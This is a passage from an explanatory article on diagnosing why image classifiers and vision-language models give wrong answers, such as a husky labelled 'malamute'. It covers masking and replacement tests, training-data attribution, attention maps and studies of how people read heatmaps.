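| Hide an equal area of cheek fur | 4.9 | 5.6 | +0.7 |
| Keep only the eyes | −1.5 | 0.6 | +2.1 |
| Replace them with a husky's blue eyes | 7.7 | 4.7 | −3.0 |
| Replace them with another husky's brown eyes | 5.2 | 5.8 | +0.6 |

If the eyes caused the error, hiding them should shrink or reverse malamute's lead, and hiding other patches of the same size should have much less effect. If the lead stays the same or grows, the hypothesis is probably wrong, although it could still be right if some other feature was enough to produce the "malamute" label without the eyes.

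In practice, the hidden parts of an image still affect the prediction, because the network also processes whatever covers them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm and ran it through a ResNet-50. The network stopped classifying the image as "flatworm" whether they removed the most important parts, the least important or random ones. Its predictions included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the worm. Across many ImageNet photographs, the predictions shifted towards a few such classes. Once a quarter of the picture was black, they had little to do with what was still visible.

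The fill colour also matters. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours for the fragments it hides. For the ResNet-50, the fragments LIME rated most important agreed across colours hardly more than random picks would.

Vision transformers largely avoid the problem because they can leave patches out of the calculation, as in the breast-scan study described earlier. A small transformer classified the image as "flatworm" or "sea slug" when parts of the flatworm were left out this way. Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half the patches blacked out also helped, but, like ROAR, retraining replaces the network that made the error.

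For a convolutional network, it is safer to hide the eyes several times with different fills, such as black, a blur and the colour of the surrounding fur, and to note the top class each time. The hypothesis gains support if the label changes from "malamute" to "husky" with every fill, whereas a change to "crossword puzzle" is probably a response to the mask itself.

### Keeping only the eyes

The opposite edit hides everything except the eyes, to test whether they alone favour "malamute" over "husky". A higher logit for malamute supports the hypothesis, while a tie or a higher logit for husky weakens it. The test compares only these two logits because the top class may be neither. Two eyes on a plain background are a very unusual image, so Petsiuk and colleagues' warning that a network may take an oval patch for a balloon applies here. A useful control is to put a husky's blue eyes in the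 same two gaps. If malamute still leads, eye colour isn't the reason.

Software can also search for the smallest part of a picture that is enough for the network's answer. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used a program called ReX, which works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into four parts, cover them in every combination, and record which combinations still give the original answer.
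2. Divide the parts that matter into smaller ones and repeat.
3. Start again from other random divisions, 20 times by default, and rank the pixels by how often they helped.
4. Restore the pixels in that order on a blank background until the original answer returns.

Kelly and colleagues compared 15 classifiers on 500 labelled ImageNet photographs. In every classifier, the average set of pixels was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. It covered 18.7% of the picture for wrong answers and 13.6% for correct ones in one version of ResNet-152, and 11.1% and 9.8% in a large vision transformer. However, each classifier made only 50 to 100 errors. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found the opposite on CIFAR-10, but it required the classifier to reach a fixed level of confidence on the remaining pixels. ReX requires only that the original class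 still comes first, sometimes with very low confidence. The size of the set is therefore a poor sign of whether an answer is wrong. Its location is more useful for the husky, because a set that leaves out the eyes would show that the network could answer "malamute" without them.

### Replacing the eyes with a husky's

Replacing the eyes leaves a complete dog in the picture, so the result usually looks more natural than a masked image. The rival class here is husky, the true answer, so the tester copies the eyes from a husky that the network classified correctly, matches their size and angle to the originals, and pastes them over. If the network's answer changes to "husky", the new eyes caused the change.

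That doesn't yet prove that the colour did. The new eyes may also differ in shape, sharpness or lighting, and the paste leaves edges. Two further edits help:

- **Paste in another husky's brown eyes.** This leaves similar edges but keeps the colour. If the answer changes here too, the pasting itself is probably responsible.
- **Recolour the original eyes blue.** This changes the colour and keeps the shape. If the answer changes only when the shape changes as well, the colour hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

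The reverse replacement is also informative. If this dog's brown eyes turn several correctly classified huskies into "malamutes", the problem extends beyond one photograph.

Some methods make the replacement inside the network instead of on the photograph. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, build on earlier work that swaps cells between the activation grids of two pictures:

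$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Here $f(I)$ is the activation grid of the original picture and $f(I')$ is that of the picture from the rival class. $a$ is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the rest, $P$ rearranges the rival's cells so that, for example, an eye can replace an eye, and $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The program repeatedly makes the swap that most raises the rival class's probability until the classifier's answer changes, and the swapped cells are the explanation.

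Two grids of 7 by 7 cells allow 49 × 49, or 2,401, possible first swaps. Earlier methods searched all of them and sometimes picked cells outside the object, which confused readers. Zhang and colleagues first outline the object in both pictures and allow swaps only within the outlines. If the two dogs cover 20 and 15 cells, 300 swaps remain. The search is faster and its result is easier to understand, but the restriction rules out the background as a cause without testing it. To diagnose an error, it would be better to run the search without the outlines as well.

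Swapping cells leaves no visible edges, but it may create a combination of activations that no photograph would produce. A cell also contains information from well beyond its own square, so swapping an "eye" cell brings some of the rest of the other dog's face with it.

### When several regions are each enough

Hiding a feature can leave the answer unchanged even if the network used that feature, because the remaining features may be enough to produce the same answer. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes a photograph of a goldfinch in which any one of three different regions, shown alone, was enough for a VGG network to identify the bird with high confidence. Two ordinary heatmaps of the same photograph did not show this.

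Shitole and colleagues divided every ImageNet validation picture into 49 squares and searched for the smallest groups of squares that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. For 80% of the pictures, 10 squares or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the area. It is less clear how many pictures have several separate groups. The paper reports an average of about two per picture, but in its own breakdown, 79% to 87% of pictures had only one, depending on the search, and 9% to 15% had two. This suggests that separate sufficient regions are real but less common than the paper's title implies.

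The number of sufficient groups also depends on how one divides the picture. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) used irregular fragments that follow the outlines in the photograph and found three to six in each of its example pictures. For cats, a single eye or ear was often enough. Removing all the groups at once had no consistent effect on the classifier's answer.

Shitole and colleagues display their results as a structured attention graph. The graph has up to three sufficient regions at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches into copies with one more square removed, labeled with the network's confidence, until that confidence falls below 40%. A large drop from one copy to the next means that the removed square mattered in that combination. For the husky, a graph might have the eyes at the top of one branch and the ears and muzzle at the top of another. The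 network would then still answer "malamute" with the eyes hidden, and its answer would change only if the ears and muzzle were hidden too.

Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% rule because a region can pass it even if the classifier gives a different answer for that region alone. This matters most for errors where the classifier was unsure. If it gave malamute a probability of 0.52 on the whole photograph, a region would need only 0.47 to count as sufficient, and husky could have 0.50 in the same region. Anyone using these graphs on an error should also require the originally predicted class to rank first in the region.

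A study with 100 people tested whether the graphs help. In the main comparison, 60 engineering students saw ten ImageNet pictures, each with two copies that had different parts covered, and chose the copy that the network was more likely to still assign to the picture's original class. They answered once without an explanation and once with either a graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from another method, I-GOS. Students with a graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for I-GOS, where guessing would give 5. The students with graphs took longer to answer, and only they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

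The other 40 people used reduced versions of the graphs. Scores fell significantly when Shitole and colleagues removed either the branches or a feature that highlighted the parts of the graph relevant to each answer.

The difference is large, but the questions favored the graphs. A graph shows the network's confidence in partly covered copies of the picture, and the questions were about other partly covered copies. Participants didn't have to explain an error, but the study does show that people who see a Grad-CAM map can hardly predict what will happen when part of the picture disappears, so editing the picture is better than guessing from the map.

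How a network responds when parts of a picture are hidden also depends on its design. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li found that older convolutional networks tend to need only a few parts of the picture and can use any of several combinations. When one such network was shown only a few squares of a photograph of a harvester, its confidence was 117% of what it had been for the whole picture. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, and most transformers combine many parts, so hiding some of them lowers the confidence gradually. The exceptions were transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network. Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to how the networks rescale their activations between layers.

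If an older network gives the same answer after the eyes are hidden, that is weak evidence against the hypothesis, and it makes sense to hide other features along with the eyes. A newer network may keep the same label while malamute's lead falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the lead is a better measure than the label.

### Searching for the regions behind a wrong answer

Testing every combination of regions by hand would take far too long. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, automated the search and tested it on misclassified pictures, which few studies of heatmaps do. Their program divides a picture into 50 regions and puts them in order of importance for a chosen class. It rates a set of regions $X$ by:

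$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

Here $U$ is the whole image and $G$ is the class's probability when only the regions in brackets are visible. A set of regions gets a high rating if showing it alone gives the class a high probability (the keep-only edit) and removing it lowers that probability (the hiding edit).

An ordinary greedy search adds the best region, rates all the remaining ones again, adds the next best, and so on. PhaseWin saves time by setting aside regions that look weak and repeatedly testing only the promising ones. Gu and colleagues collected 2,000 misclassified ImageNet pictures for each of three classifiers. These are the results for ResNet-101, with the wrong prediction as the target and then with the true class:

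| Method | Wrong class, insertion | Wrong class, deletion | True class, insertion | True class, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| RISE | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Greedy search | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| PhaseWin | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

Better methods have higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores. With the wrong class as the target, PhaseWin scored close to the greedy search while running the network 987 times per picture instead of 1,738. The methods ranked in much the same order on the other two classifiers, both versions of CLIP, where PhaseWin's insertion scores were 0.64 and 0.43.

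The comparison favors the two searches because they choose regions by nearly the same measure that the test uses. Their scores show that a few regions are often enough to reproduce the wrong answer, but not that a person would learn the cause of the error from seeing those regions.

As PhaseWin restored the regions one by one, the true class's probability in ResNet-101 peaked at 0.61 on average. For the average to be that high, the peak must have been above 0.5 in more than a fifth of the misclassified pictures, and the network always picks a class with a probability above 0.5. So it would have classified those pictures correctly if it had seen only part of each one. But the search used the correct label to choose those parts, so this doesn't prove that the remaining parts caused the errors.

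Gu and colleagues explain one class at a time, so regions that support husky and malamute equally can still rank first. For the misclassified husky, one could replace the probability in the formula with how much higher malamute scores than husky. Each region would still cover about 1,000 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so an eye and the fur around it would often fall in the same region.

### Tracing the error to training pictures

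An edit can test only features someone has thought of, and the cause may not be in the photograph. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one of these errors, the Grad-CAM heatmap lay mostly on the sheep, so it looked right. Hiding parts of the sheep would not have revealed the cause, but adding a red square to the picture might have.

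Their method looks for the cause in the training pictures. Like parameter-space saliency, it starts from how the error depends on the network's weights:

1. For the misclassified picture, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the true label. This is the direction in which a small change to the weights would make the error worse.
2. Calculate the same gradient for each training picture with its own label.
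3. Compare the two directions by their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
4. Sort the training pictures by this score. Further training on a picture with a positive score would help the network get the misclassified picture right, and further training on one with a negative score would do the opposite.
5. For the pictures of interest, calculate how the score changes with each pixel of the *training* picture. This gives a heatmap of the part that mattered.

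In symbols, the score of a training picture is:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\rVert}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on each picture and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

Bacha and George searched the training data for pictures that had led their network to label a photograph of a sheep "dog". The most harmful were a picture of a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep. The heatmap for the second picture marked the dog. Without that heatmap, someone might have assumed that the network had learned to associate the sheep with the label "dog", which would call for a different correction.

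Adding more pictures of sheep that look like this one would make more sense than deleting the dalmatian, which was a good picture of a dog. The picture with both animals could be cropped or given both labels. Bacha and George didn't test whether any of these changes would correct the error, and this is their only example of an ordinary misclassification.

Bacha and George tested the heatmaps on 1,000 pairs of helpful training pictures and test pictures from CIFAR-10. They kept only the 20% of pixels in the training picture with the highest scores and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. So the maps do find pixels that matter in helpful pictures. For harmful ones, the evidence comes from another experiment with coloured squares. As they added the square to more of the dog training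 pictures, the network mistook more ships with the same square for dogs, and the maps of the most harmful pictures marked the square more strongly.

For the husky, the most harmful training pictures might be brown-eyed malamutes, or huskies mislabelled "malamute". Another simple check is to count how many training huskies have brown eyes. The direct test is to correct or remove the suspect pictures, retrain, and see whether the answer changes. Because a narrow error like this one may disappear after any retraining, the result needs to be compared with networks retrained after removing the same number of random pictures.

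### Choosing a remedy

Many networks shrink a photograph to about 224 by 224 pixels, which can remove the detail that separates two breeds. If an expert can name the breed from the original but not from the shrunken copy, the network needs a larger input and usually retraining. If the expert can't decide even from the original, showing the user both classes may be the best option, provided the true class usually ranks second, as it did in most of the tree-bark errors.

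After any change, the network needs testing on new brown-eyed huskies and also on malamutes, since the change may simply turn malamutes into "huskies".

| Test outcome | Probable cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who haven't seen the labels agree with the network | Wrong label on the test picture | Relabel it, and check similar pictures |
| Harmful training pictures have wrong labels, or show both classes under one label | Faulty training labels | Relabel or crop them, then retrain |
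| Blue eyes change the answer to "husky", other brown eyes don't, and few training huskies have brown eyes | Too little variety in training | Add pictures of brown-eyed huskies |
| Adding something that isn't in the photograph, such as a red square, corrects the answer | A misleading clue in the training pictures | Add pictures without the clue, or remove it |
| An expert can name the breed from the original but not from the shrunken copy | Lost detail | Raise the resolution and retrain |
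| An expert can't decide from the original, and the true class usually comes second | Too little evidence in the picture | Offer the top two classes |

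## Vision-language models that look in the right place and answer wrongly

Many people now identify things in pictures by asking a vision-language model, a program that takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of classes. Someone could show it the husky photograph, ask for the breed and get the answer "malamute". People often use an attention map to show which part of the picture the model relied on. Like a class heatmap, this map can cover the right part when the answer is wrong.

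### How an attention map is made

A vision-language model has two main parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each one into an image token, which is a list of numbers. A language model then processes the image tokens along with the question and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that several research teams have studied, uses 576 image tokens in a 24-by-24 grid.

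The language model in LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. An attention head collects information from earlier tokens:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}} \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The head calculates $q$ from the token at the current position, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ from each token $i$ that it can attend to. The vector $q$ has $d$ entries. The attention weights $a_i$ are never negative and add up to 1, and the head's output $o$ is the average of the vectors $v_i$, weighted by $a_i$.

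To draw a map, researchers take the model's attention weights on the image tokens as it produces its answer and lay them out as a grid. LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads, so each token of the answer has 1,024 maps. Researchers usually average the maps across the heads in each layer, and often across several layers.

An attention weight shows how much a head read from a patch, but not what it read or how that affected the answer. Suppose a head gives the husky's eyes a weight of 0.5, and the list $v$ for the eyes would, at a weight of 1, lower the "husky" logit by 3.0 and raise the "malamute" logit by 1.2. The head then changes the two logits by −1.5 and +0.6. If the eyes were blue and $v$ had the opposite effect, the weight could still be 0.5, and the map would look the same because it doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered a logit.

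An attention map also has no target class. The attention weights are fixed before the model chooses its next word, so "husky" and "malamute" share the same map. A class heatmap can hide evidence for a rival class, but subtracting the rival's map may reveal it. Attention weights alone don't provide a second map to subtract.

As in other vision transformers, the patches also exchange information, so a large weight on the token for the eyes doesn't prove that the model used the pixels of the eyes.

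### Attention to the evidence in wrong answers

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied where models attend when they answer wrongly. They used questions from VisualCOT, a dataset in which people marked the region of each picture that contains the evidence for the answer. For each layer, they compared the average attention to tokens inside and outside that region, separately for right and wrong answers.

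The early layers attended mostly to the words of the question. The deeper layers attended more to the picture, and much more to the evidence than to the rest of it, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right place, but its answer connected the brand "Logitech" with "nano receiver". Liu and colleagues suspect that the two terms often appear together in its training text.

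This comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers had well-placed attention. The average could be high because most of them had it, or because a minority had attention very concentrated on the evidence.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether highlighting the attended region would help:

1. Use about 100 annotated examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the marked evidence.
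2. For a new picture, average the attention from those layers, remove isolated bright patches and blur the result.
3. Darken the picture where attention was low, down to half its original brightness.
4. Ask the same question about the darkened picture.

They tested this on eight models from the LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 families, with questions that mostly required reading text in documents, receipts and photographs. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average. Simply telling the models to attend to the evidence changed that share by less than one point.

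The smaller LLaVA-NeXT model gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. But for technical reasons, Liu and colleagues used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to highlight the pictures for this model and for InternVL3.5, so the gains for these two models aren't evidence that they had failed to use what they attended to themselves. The four models tested with their own attention maps gained 5.5 points on average, and their wrong answers fell by between 11% and 21%.

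The first step also favours maps that look right to people. For the larger Qwen model, the selected layers ranked an evidence patch above another patch in 79.1% of random pairs, compared with 57.0% for an average over all layers. Selecting layers this way is sensible for finding a region to highlight, but it is a poor way to find out what the model used, because the layers that determined the answer may be among the other 90%.

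### Counting the fifth ring

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five commercial models on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes or a chessboard with an extra row. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

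The models did worst on small details. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2.12% of the time and the parts of altered car logos 0.44% of the time. People working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. The models all date from 2025. Newer ones may count better, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 had similar problems.

Vo, Dang and colleagues also report that a model can attend to the correct region and still answer wrongly. Given an Audi badge with a fifth ring, such a model would attend to all five rings and answer "four". The map would correctly show where the rings are, and a reader could count them on it.

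Two further experiments suggest that the models' answers came from what they had learned about the subject. When the researchers wrote the subject's name on the picture, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. When they removed the background, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. But removing the background also removes distractions, so the improvement doesn't prove that the background had reminded the models of the familiar version.

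In a separate test, a simple classifier predicted the number of legs from the output of vision encoders with 95.26% accuracy. The test presumably used open models, because the commercial models' internals are private. The result shows that encoders can preserve information about the extra leg, but the language model may not be able to use it in that form.

### Two papers with the same figures

Only a few researchers have counted how often a model attends to the right place when it answers wrongly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) both report that attention was well placed in about 15% of failures and scattered in about 22% of correct answers.

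The matching figures don't confirm each other, because the two papers describe the same project. The first paper's seven authors all worked on the second, and both papers use the same code, the same examples and, for their main analysis, the same 3,090 questions. They also differ in places. For example, after one change to the Qwen2-VL model, the first paper gives its accuracy as 60% and the second as 65%, though both call this a gain of 5 points over 55%.

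In about 15 of 100 wrong answers that LLaVA-1.5 gave to questions about whether an object is present, its attention formed a single tight group of patches on the relevant object. For example, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be from 9% to 23%, and it may be quite different for other models or questions.

The 22% is harder to interpret because neither paper gives the number of correct answers examined. Most of these cases involved questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?", where scattered attention is reasonable. But the benchmark named as the source contains only questions about objects, so the rainy-day example must come from elsewhere.

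Mann and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the attention map predicts a correct answer. They measured how scattered it was by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i m_i \log m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of the image's attention that falls on patch $i$. $H$ ranges from 0, when all the attention is on one patch, to 6.4, when it is spread evenly over LLaVA's 576 patches. Mann and colleagues called a map scattered if its $H$ was above 4.5, the value for an even spread over about 90 patches.

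Across the 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with entropy (−0.012) or with the number of separate groups of attended patches (0.001). Neither measure depends on whether the attention is on the right object, so a tight spot on an empty wall gets the same entropy as an equally tight spot on the chair. These results show that a sharp map is no reason to trust an answer, but they leave open whether attention on the right object is a reason to trust it.

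Asking the same question ten times, with some randomness in the answers, was a better guide to whether the model was right. When all ten answers agreed, they were correct 90.8% of the time. Users can do this without access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model answers from prior knowledge instead of from the image. The counting tests are the best evidence for this, since most wrong answers were what someone would say without looking at the altered detail. Liu and colleagues also favour this explanation for some errors, and point out that many of these models combine a large language model with a relatively small vision encoder.

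General knowledge doesn't explain all of these errors. Vo, Dang and colleagues also made grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The grids were new, so the models couldn't have learned what the odd cell should contain, but they still got only 22.44% right. More than half of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells, so an expectation can also come from the picture itself. General knowledge also doesn't obviously explain why a model would answer "No" when its attention is on a chair.

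A second explanation is that **later layers wrongly process the information that attention retrieved**. Mann and colleagues looked for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to estimate the answer at that point. In one case, the PaliGemma model answered "No" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?", although its attention was tightly focused on the dog, which had a red collar. Evidence for "Yes" built up over roughly the first ten layers, then fell sharply by layer 14.

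The suppression of the right answer fits this explanation well, but it is a single case, and the model gave "No" a probability of only 0.546. The logit lens is also an estimate, because the earlier layers weren't trained to work directly with the final output step.

Mann and colleagues found broader evidence that the layers' internal activations contain information about errors. They trained simple classifiers on these activations to predict whether an answer to the object questions was correct. The classifiers ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in 95.6% of random pairs for LLaVA-1.5, 97.1% for Qwen2-VL and 73.8% for PaliGemma. A more complex classifier trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all layers reached 72.5%. This suggests that much of the difference between right and wrong answers lies in what the model does with the information it attends to, though it doesn't show which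 step produced the error.

The first two explanations overlap, because prior knowledge could be the reason later layers suppress the right answer. But if prior knowledge is responsible, the wrong answers should mostly be familiar ones. In another of Mann and colleagues' examples, LLaVA's attention formed three groups on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. Four isn't the usual number of baseball players in a picture, so a misreading seems more likely.

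The third explanation is that **attention is a poor measure of what the model uses**. The weights don't show what information a head read, and averaging across heads can hide a single head that read something important elsewhere. In LLaVA-1.5, Mann and colleagues found that attention became much more concentrated at layer 2 and then changed little for 28 layers. They conclude that a map from a later layer may reflect information the model read much earlier.

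Liu and colleagues describe LLaVA-1.5 differently: they found little attention to the picture in the early layers and gradually more in the deeper ones. Both accounts could be true, because Liu and colleagues measured how much attention the picture gets, while the other account measures how concentrated that attention is. But the description of the model depends a lot on which layer and measure researchers choose.

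Attention is still relevant, however. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. As in a deletion test, these drops should be compared with those from masking an equal number of random patches.

*Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the attention in an earlier type of question-answering model with attention to the regions people would need for each answer. Accuracy rose by 8.00%, while random attention lowered it by 7.39%. The model had originally answered only about half of the benchmark's questions correctly, so it still made many errors even with ideal attention.

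Chen and colleagues also looked at wrong answers with reasonable attention and found two causes. Sometimes the model failed to recognise what it attended to, such as a policeman. In other cases, the question required several regions and the model attended to only some of them. For a question involving both a van and people with a bag, one version of the model attended to the people, another to the van, and both answered wrongly. A map can therefore look well placed to a reader who checks only the most obvious object.

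### Failing to see and failing to know

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated errors by asking follow-up questions instead of examining attention. They showed four open models pictures of plants, animals, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and asked questions that required knowledge about the subject. They had removed any question that one of the models could answer from a blank picture.

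For each picture, they first checked whether the model recognised the subject. It had to answer "yes" to the correct name and "no" to three wrong names of the same kind. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they repeated the question with the subject's name in it. For example, a model that failed to say where "this insect" is native might succeed when asked about the pale tussock moth.

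These are the results as shares of all questions, with the range across the four models:

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Subject recognised, answer right only with the name given | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Subject recognised, answer wrong even with the name given | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

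Most errors therefore came after recognition. Those in the largest group came mainly from missing knowledge, which no change in attention would fix. The middle group is closer to the puzzling case, because the model could recognise the subject and had learned the fact but didn't connect them. Earlier researchers found that such failures occur because the model recognises the subject too late in its layers for the later steps to look up the fact.

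A model that guessed at random would pass the recognition check about 6% of the time, and a model that answers "yes" to a name might not have produced that name unprompted. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues treat the categories as practical labels, not as proof of what caused each error. They also didn't measure where the models attended, so we can't tell from the table how many of these errors had a well-placed map.

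The husky question needs a slightly different version, because the breed's name is the answer. One could ask the model what colour the dog's eyes are, and separately, without the picture, whether Siberian huskies can have brown eyes. Getting the eye colour wrong suggests a problem with perception, while getting the fact about the breed wrong suggests a gap in knowledge. If both answers are right and the model still calls the dog a malamute, the problem is more likely to be in how it combines or weighs the evidence.

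### Missed and misjudged findings in radiology

Radiologists make a similar distinction about their own errors. In the 1970s, Harold Kundel and colleagues tracked the eyes of radiologists searching for lung nodules on chest X-rays, and sorted the misses into three types. In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In a recognition error, the radiologist looked at it too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error, the radiologist looked at it for longer but judged it to be normal or unimportant.

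A wrong answer with misplaced attention resembles a search error. Well-placed attention makes a search error less likely, but it doesn't show which of the other two kinds of error occurred. When a person reads the image, the time they spend looking at the nodule helps to tell those two apart. An attention weight doesn't provide the same information, because an attention head can give a patch a large weight even if the encoder has lost the detail needed to answer correctly.

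Where people look also seems to be a better guide to whether they answer correctly than attention is for many models. Chen and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they answered questions about pictures. The correlation between looking at the relevant regions and answering correctly varied by question type and reached 0.329. For models with attention spread over a grid, the correlation was typically very low and sometimes negative. Those models are older than the ones in the other studies, but the result is a reason not to read an attention map like a record of someone's gaze.

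The distinction between recognition and decision errors matters more as vision-language models move into radiology. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts reports on X-rays and mammograms, and examines it with attention analysis and Grad-CAM heatmaps that change with the question. The model isn't cleared for clinical use. If a model like this wrongly called a nodule harmless while its attention map covered the nodule, it would be useful to ask it to describe the nodule's size and edges. A wrong description would suggest a recognition error, while a correct one would suggest a decision error.

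## What people conclude from a convincing heatmap beside a wrong answer

In an early user study from the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of heatmaps for the same picture, one from VGG-16 and one from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Both networks had classified every picture correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). Ratings averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so people could pick the better network from its maps. The study didn't test whether someone who sees the label "malamute" beside a map of a husky's face would notice the mistake.

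To find out what people conclude from a convincing heatmap beside a wrong answer, a study has to include wrong answers and record whether people accept them. Many studies record opinions instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether the maps made them trust the classification. A convincing map beside a wrong label could get the highest ratings on both.

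### More confidence, but not more accuracy

The newest evidence is about the maps, not their readers. In their X-ray study of November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues calculated what a hospital would gain by keeping only the positive findings with the best-placed maps. In Hanoi, 56.6% of their convolutional network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping the half whose maps focused most on the chest lowered that share to 50.3%, while keeping the half in which the network was most confident lowered it to 42.1%. At the hospital that supplied the training data, selecting by map raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

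Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from the network's confidence and checked whether adding information about the map improved it. It didn't, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Among equally confident findings, more focused maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. A doctor who learned which maps to distrust at one hospital might therefore distrust the wrong ones at another. However, the researchers didn't test any doctors, who may notice more in a map than how much of it falls on the chest.

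*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) reports an experiment that tested people directly, though with visual pattern puzzles instead of photographs. The 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could change their answer along the way. The researchers told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Accuracy rose when people saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. The group was small and the explanations weren't heatmaps, but the staged design separates the effect of the answer from that of the explanation, which most heatmap studies don't do.

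Radiologists describe a similar gain in confidence. One interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". That confidence is misplaced when the heatmap is well placed but the answer is wrong.

The same caution applies to contrastive maps. Wang and colleagues reported at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023 that these maps raise users' confidence. That would help only if users became more confident when the classifier was right and less confident when it was wrong.

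In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They found that heatmaps and similar methods were more often linked to better opinions of the AI, while their effect on decisions and overreliance was less clear. Explanations based on examples or named concepts did better in several studies. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

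### Is it a lorikeet?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran a much larger test with photographs in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed people a picture, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. In one case, the network had labelled a bee eater, a colourful bird, as a "lorikeet", so the correct response was "no".

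There were 161 participants for ImageNet pictures and 159 for dog breeds. Everyone first saw a short definition of the predicted class and three sample pictures of it. Each person then worked with one of five displays:

- The label and the confidence only.
- A Grad-CAM map as well.
- A map from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that best preserve the class's score.
- A map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object and takes no account of the classifier.
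- The three training pictures of the predicted class that the network found most similar to this one, known as nearest neighbours.

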